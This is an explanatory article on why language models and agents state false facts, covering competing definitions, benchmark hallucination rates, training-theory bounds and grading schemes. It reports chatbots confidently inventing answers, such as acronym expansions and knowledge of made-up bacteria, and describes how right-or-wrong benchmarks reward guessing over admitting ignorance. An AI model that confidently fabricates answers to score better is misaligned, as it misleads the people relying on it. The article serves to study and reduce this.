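# Hallucinated facts in LLM agents, and how far retrieval and rule-based grounding prevent them

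## What hallucination means and how an LLM agent produces text

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Examples include a court case that never took place, a wrong date, or a clause that a contract does not contain. Because a hallucination reads like the true statements around it, people act on it. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after its support chatbot wrongly stated that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after booking.

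Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it plans, uses tools such as web search, reads the results and acts. Developers try to base the output of both on evidence, mainly by giving the model relevant documents (retrieval) and by limiting or checking its statements with fixed rules in code. How much either method can help depends on how the model produces text.

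### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A 300-word answer takes several hundred runs of the model.

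Suppose the text so far is "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to". The winner was the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse, but the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami often comes up in writing about the prize, so a model might give "Jon" a probability of 60% and "Haruki" 15% (these percentages are invented). If the model draws "Haruki", "Murakami" is nearly certain to follow, and the text continues in the same confident tone, perhaps with the jury's reasons. No step in the procedure checks whether the sentence is true. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, calls such errors a natural result of the design, because the same statistical prediction produces both accurate and inaccurate sentences.

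The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the model answers. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The weights contain no table of facts that an engineer could read and correct, so researchers mostly infer a model's parametric knowledge from its answers. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the question, the developer's instructions, earlier messages and any documents or tool results. Grounded output is text that the model is meant to base on evidence in the context. The weights and the context both influence every token, and where they conflict, the output may follow either.

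### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a company will publish its next results and to put the date in a calendar. The model first writes a thought, a line or two of planning that says to search the company's investor page. It then writes an action, in this case a search request in a fixed format. Ordinary software outside the model recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the context as an observation. The model reads the longer context and writes its next thought, then a calendar request, and so on until it writes a closing message to the user. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

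Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give a more formal account. An agent has no direct access to the true state of its surroundings, s, so it maintains a "belief state", b, which is its current picture of the situation. In each round it uses b and the user's goal, g, to form a plan, p = Φ(b, g). It turns the plan into an action, a, which changes the surroundings, and receives an observation, o. It stores the action and the observation in memory and updates b. In the paper's equations, the new observation depends on the old belief state as well as on the surroundings, so an agent with a false picture may misread correct evidence.

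When a chatbot writes a false sentence, a person usually reads it next. An agent often takes its own output as input to the following round, so it may act on a false sentence before anyone reads it. For this reason, Lin and colleagues apply the word "hallucination" to operations as well as statements, and include errors in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. This very wide definition covers a plan with faulty logic even if every fact in it is right, which many people would simply call a bad plan.

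### False and unsupported are different faults

A factuality error is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true. The table below uses the Nobel example to show the difference. In each row, a user gives the model one document and asks who won the 2023 literature prize.

| The document | The model's answer | True? | Supported? | Error |
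|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Fosse won | Fosse | Yes | Yes | None |
| Describes Fosse's early plays and omits the prize | Fosse | Yes | No | Faithfulness |
| Reports, wrongly, that Murakami won | Murakami | No | Yes | Factuality |
| Describes Fosse's early plays and omits the prize | Murakami | No | No | Both |

The true but unsupported answer is harmless in a quiz but a defect in a legal brief or a set of minutes, because a reader who goes to the source won't find the claim there. It has the same cause as the answer in the last row. The document doesn't contain the information, so the model fills the gap from its weights, though this time the result is true. The false but supported answer is a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval, because the model did what the user asked and the answer would pass a check against the document, but the reader is still misinformed. Grounding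 acts directly on faithfulness, but improves factuality only as far as the sources are true.

Which of these errors count as hallucinations depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

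### The dispute over the word

The word "hallucination" came into language research through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation research then supplied a division that is still in use. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. One system's summary of a news article contained the intrinsic hallucination "former London mayor", which used the article's own terms but misrepresented what it reported. Other summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations, adding the first name "Nigel" or the year 2016, neither of which was in the article. Both types are unfaithful to the source, but an extrinsic addition can still be true, so this division is different from the one between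 false and unsupported claims.

The meaning of "hallucination" broadened as chatbots began to answer questions without a source document. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still defined it as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a provided source, but Liu and colleagues recount that many later writers stretched "source" to include world knowledge. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define it broadly as content that is "factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of usage, found no formal and consistent definition. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, found the same inconsistency across 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations by hand. This is troubling because researchers test automatic detectors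 against human judgements.

Some would replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without any intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists three advantages: the term does not suggest that a program has sensory experiences, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it does not imply malice. The same paper concedes that it is still a metaphor from psychiatry. NIST adopted it as the official name of the risk, noting complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. *AI Hallucinations* favours "fact fabrication", among other terms. Changing the word settles little, since NIST's "confabulation" covers false content, departures from the prompt and self-contradiction, which makes it about as broad as "hallucination".

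Liu and colleagues propose keeping the word "hallucination" but requiring anyone who uses it to specify three things: a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. A model hallucinates if at least one claim in its output is false under those settings. The Sherlock Holmes answer is a hallucination if the policy makes the passage the final authority, but not if real-world facts override the passage. The scheme exposes hidden assumptions well, but I doubt that it covers every older definition.

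A claim that the source neither confirms nor contradicts counts as "unknown" and is not labeled a hallucination, unless the evaluator adds a rule that anything the source omits is false. Many extrinsic hallucinations are claims of this type.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) propose the strictest definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They classify answers such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but maybe" as expressed uncertainty, even when the content is wrong, because the reader has a cue to check. They then divide confident errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, without adding hints. Anyone with access to the model can run this test.

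If some variant brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variant succeeds, the error is a "confabulation", here in a much narrower sense than NIST's. The distinction bears on the remedy. A semantic illusion shows that the weights already hold the fact and that better prompting may be enough, whereas a confabulation probably calls for outside knowledge, through retrieval or retraining. (Their re-test of 14 existing methods found semantic illusions far easier to correct.)

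According to Kim and colleagues, about ten paraphrases of a question are enough to give stable labels. More paraphrases can only move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound. They ran the test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions and no documents. Of the questions the models failed, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction allowing "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. These shares may be quite different in the much larger models of late 2026.

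The drop to 4% is also partly due to the labelling rule. When no variant of a question gets a correct answer, the rule moves the question to expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under any variant, even if it answered the original wording with full confidence. A user who typed the original wording still saw a confident falsehood. The taxonomy is useful for diagnosing what a model can recall, but it can undercount the confident falsehoods that users see.

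Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 reported doing so in their own work. In the audit, 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, which retrieval can supply, but most of those had never checked whether rewording the question would be enough.

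### Why published rates do not compare

Even researchers who agree on what to count divide by different totals. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. Model B gets 5 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 90.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 37% | 5% |
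| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 37/43 = 86% | 5/95 = 5% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 37/94 = 39% | 5/10 = 50% |

The 86% figure uses the hallucination rate defined in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of recall without documents or tools from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The rate is i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. It measures how often a model asserts something false when it fails to produce the right answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the total for one of its two rates. By that method, shown in the last row, model B looks worse than model A.

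OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, is a real counterpart to Model A. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives it 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%. This rate is easily misread as the share of all answers that are false. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, explained it that way, but credited Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. On the benchmark's own definition, Gemini answered about 40 questions in 100 incorrectly.

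The gap persists among current models. In the December 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it does not get right. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model errs in everyday use, because the test's designers chose hard questions. Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

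A long answer may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, so evaluators split the text into separate claims and count those that are false or that the source does not support. OpenAI published error rates per claim and per response for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For its older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did slightly better per claim but slightly worse per response.

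## Why training leads models to state false facts

OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT are for finished products, which the company had already trained to make fewer mistakes. The tendency to state falsehoods starts earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot through post-training, which uses example conversations and rewards for good answers.

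Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a base model can be expected to state falsehoods even if every text it learns from is true. Errors in web data are therefore not the only cause. The proof has to account for a few trivial models that never err, such as a program that always outputs "I don't know" or one that copies out a random training document. Both predict text very poorly, though, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

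### Generating a statement and classifying one

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts that a model might produce into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. If Mia Holdner was born on 1 April, V contains "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April" and "I don't know Mia Holdner's birthday", and E contains the 364 versions of the first sentence that give a different date. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of texts in each set.

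They then set up a test in which a classifier labels each item as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are random draws from E. The share of items the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Tossing a coin would give an err_iiv of 0.5.

Any base model can serve as this classifier. The model assigns a probability to every text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so one can label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. The theorem then links the classifier's mistakes to the model's own output:

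err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that falls in E. If E consists of plausible falsehoods, this is the hallucination rate.
- |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) is a rough measure of miscalibration. Take the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and work out what share they make up of the training distribution and what share of the model's output. δ is the difference between the two shares.

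The classifier can fail in two ways. One is to accept a falsehood, which it does only if the model generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the probability that the model generates an accepted falsehood is at least twice that falsehood's share of the test.

The classifier can also reject a valid text because the model gave it too low a probability. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. If δ is near zero, about 20% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, which is small, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

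For birthday questions, |V|/|E| is 2/364, because each question has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the items and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01 = 0.1845, so at least about 18% of the model's answers are false. The 10% is illustrative, because Kalai and colleagues do not measure err_iiv for any real model.

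With a δ of 0.2, the same calculation would give no bound at all. But there is good reason to expect a base model to have a small δ. Pretraining adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives lower probability to the training text. If the model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by one constant (and rescaling the total to 1) would lower the loss. Training would normally find such an easy improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

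### Facts that appear only once

The classifier's error rate, err_iiv, depends largely on whether the truth follows a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier trained on enough English can reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake before. As a result, err_iiv is low and models rarely misspell words. A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so if the date is missing from the training data, the classifier does no better than chance.

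*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) links such arbitrary facts to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20/100. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species have not yet been recorded.

Suppose the training data contains 100 mentions of birthdays. Fifty concern Einstein, thirty concern ten actors with three mentions each, and twenty concern people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. As with the birds, about 20% of further mentions will concern people who are missing from the data. A calibrated base model gives dates for those people as often as the training text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore state that if 20% of birthday facts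 appear exactly once in the training data, a base model can be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Of the 31 people in the example, 20 (65%) appear once. The errors don't have to be about those 20 people. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that reproduces every date in its training data, even one that appears once, and guesses only for people whose dates are not in that data. Its hallucination rate is still very close to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears once, so no proof could raise the bound much.

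The full theorem subtracts three terms from the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N matters in small datasets. With a million examples it is about 0.12, which would cut a floor of 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples it is only about 0.015.

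Names of capital cities appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore sets no lower bound on errors about them, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat them all over the web, so their singleton rate should also be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues answer that the theorem gives only a lower bound, so errors can have other causes, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their answer is sound, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low hallucination rate.

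### Testing the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the slope expected from the simple rule, but it is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

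Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. They deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating some training examples many times, which made the models overconfident about those examples. If the theory is right, this should allow fewer hallucinations. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

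These results support the general relationship, but less strongly than the 40% figure alone would. The hallucination rate is measured on text that the model generates unprompted, so part of the gain may come from the model generating the repeated facts more often, a side effect that Miao and Kearns acknowledge. The journal also lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers, so the paper is a less independent check of their theory.

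The larger limitation is that the theorem constrains only calibrated models. A model that always outputs "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 on ordinary training text, so the lower bound falls below zero. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and Kalai and colleagues write that post-trained models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their theorem explains where falsehoods come from but can't predict how many remain in a current chatbot. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks that reward guessing for those that remain.

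The setting is also highly simplified. Every text is either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. Questions come from the same distribution as the training data. The singleton result assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, but a real person's surname may hint at a nationality or home town. Such hints would lower the true error rate, while errors in the training data would raise it. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

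### Other causes of false statements

Real training data contain falsehoods, and base models repeat them. Kalai and colleagues consider this too obvious to need a theorem, and cite studies in which models reproduced popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training removes some of these errors.

Training data can also go out of date. Parametric knowledge stops at the training cut-off, so a model with no newer document in its context may name a former minister as the present one. In the terms of the proof, that answer has moved from V to E since training. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, would not call this a hallucination. His example is a learner who was taught that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. A user who gets the old answer in a confident tone is still misinformed, and retrieval can supply the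 current answer.

Other errors arise because the model represents its input badly. The preprint gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The models probably fail because they receive tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. A search would not have helped, because the task required no new facts.

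Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same weakness in a simple form. They predict each word from the two before it. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt, and likewise "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

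Random sampling also causes errors, such as "Haruki" in the Nobel Prize example. Always taking the most likely token would prevent that error, but it can't supply a fact that the weights lack. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Without random sampling, it would presumably have given the same wrong date each time.

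Finally, teaching a model new facts after pretraining can cause hallucinations. According to the preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. Miao and Kearns cite another 2024 study, by Kang and colleagues, in which unfamiliar fine-tuning data increased hallucination. A common explanation is that, along with the facts, the model learns a habit of giving confident answers that its weights do not support.

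### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. Any mismatch between the model's answer and the correct one counts as a hallucination.

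Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It lists all the models and all the questions, then defines the true answers, f, so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. The table shows the first three steps with yes-or-no questions. The answers in bold are the ones that f contradicts.

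| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| The truth, f | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is wrong on at least one question, and a variant of the construction makes each one wrong on infinitely many. But the ground-truth function f is constructed only to make the models wrong. Xu and colleagues show that each model errs in some possible world, not that it errs about facts such as birthdays in this one. They reply that their formal world is part of the real world, and they point to tasks that take more computing time than existing models have, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. They also concede that the proof does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Most of the hallucinations that worry users are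 on such problems.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but almost nobody asks one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

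However, the guarantee may require an enormous amount of training data. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or truth, so their guarantee can't rely on a model generalising from one question to another. Their result is compatible with the singleton theorem, which describes what happens when the training data don't cover all the facts.

Another reply is that a model can abstain. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues partly accept this. Under their definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it doesn't match f, but they also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that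 their main theorem does not apply to models with access to external knowledge.

Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" is not a wrong answer, but argues that errors are still inevitable because a useful system has to generalise. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, people expect it to work out 1 × 2, although nobody gave it the answer. Any system that goes beyond its records in an unpredictable world will sometimes be wrong, and so will a second model trained to catch its errors. This argument is persuasive, but Xu doesn't estimate how often errors occur, and a system could still guess only in cases where it is nearly always right.

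Later researchers have tried to work out what a system gives up by avoiding errors. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) study an idealised generator that receives valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. It can keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. For some uncountably infinite collections of languages, what the generator can achieve depends on both the error rate allowed and the breadth required, meaning how much of the language its output must cover.

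Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, gives a sharper result for yes-or-no questions. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. No program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain or give any answer on the rest. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have an answer. The result holds for both rule-based and neural systems, but only in sufficiently complex domains. For arithmetic with addition alone, an algorithm can in principle answer every question correctly.

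## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

The simplest way for a model to avoid a false answer is to abstain, and post-training could in principle teach it to do so whenever its weights lack a fact. But chatbots still guess often. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none expressed any doubt. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how the field grades its models.

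### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a question asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Under this kind of grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty get the same score. WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, was a partial exception. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a made-up answer may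 still score higher than "I don't know".

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Calibration error does not measure guessing well, because a model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training data, designs and methods, so a change that makes a model more cautious can look like a step backwards. The table shows this for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran the test twice, once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess.

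| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, the older o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt also asks the models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The instruction turned about 62 percentage points of GPT-5-mini's abstentions into 6 points of right answers and 56 points of wrong ones. Its abstentions were therefore mostly justified, since only about one in ten of the guesses that replaced them was right.

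Better search tools would not remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no available answer. But leaderboards can't fully explain why models guess, because developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training whatever outside benchmarks reward, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

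p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Answering is better than abstaining when the model's confidence is above t. The table shows the case of a model with 60% confidence in its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
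| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, "I don't know" would earn 0.75 points.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's load limit could be dangerous. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, the question doesn't indicate how cautious the model should be. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. A good model would then guess freely when the penalty is 0 and abstain more often as the penalty rises.

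They tested the idea on four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently. The same model then compared its two answers. If they were consistent, the software kept the first one, and if not, it recorded an abstention. The next table shows what this consistency check did when the question did not mention any scoring rule. (The error rates come from subtracting the published score at a penalty of 1 from the accuracy, so they are approximate.)

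| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in all four models, by two-thirds or more in three of them. It also discarded some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

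Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the version with the check scored higher in every case. At a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The gain at a penalty of 0 is weaker evidence for the check, because abstaining has no benefit there and they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

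Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check alone had. But the models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

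The experiment shows that open rubrics would stop penalising developers for a useful safeguard, but not that training models with them would reduce guessing in ordinary conversation, where users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests that leave the scoring rules unstated are closer to real use.

### Signals of knowing inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal computation distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found signals of this kind. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people. The analysis used "features", which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

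In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, so the model answers. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default stays active and the model declines to say which sport he plays. Artificially activating the "known entity" features for Batkin made the model answer that he played chess.

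Some hallucinations may arise because the model recognises a name without having the requested fact, and recognition alone may be enough to suppress the refusal. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one he did not write. The intervention on Batkin is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but it covers one older model and short questions. The tracing method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

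Another 2025 paper, *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the small computing units inside a network, were enough to predict whether an answer would be a hallucination. Amplifying these neurons made the models more compliant, for example more likely to accept a false premise in a question. The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in base models, which suggests that the problem begins in pretraining. This fits the statistical account of base models, but the results do not show how much of today's guessing comes from these neurons.

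Researchers can use invented names to test for such a signal without examining the model's internals. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria and asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each one. The models could choose "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", and the prompt told them to reply "NA" if the species was not real. Half of the names were entirely invented, such as "Amber Field" and *Solispira lumina*. The other half combined an invented word with a real genus or species name, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*.

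The models wrongly claimed some knowledge in 33.6% of about 11,400 replies. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%. The lowest and highest rates both came from small, cheap models. Kalai and colleagues had argued that size isn't decisive, because recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. In their example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

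Permission to abstain had little effect on one weak model, Llama 3 8B. It claimed to know 98% of the names when the prompt did not mention "NA" and 97.5% when it did. Only a longer prompt, which defined each level by criteria such as the number of published articles, lowered the figure substantially, and it was still 74%.

The 33.6% includes answers in which a model rated its knowledge of a fake species as "limited", which Münch and colleagues counted as a hallucination. That is an error, but a milder one than inventing the species' shape and habitat. Invented names may also be an easy test, since models tend to make up answers more often about obscure facts than about invented names.

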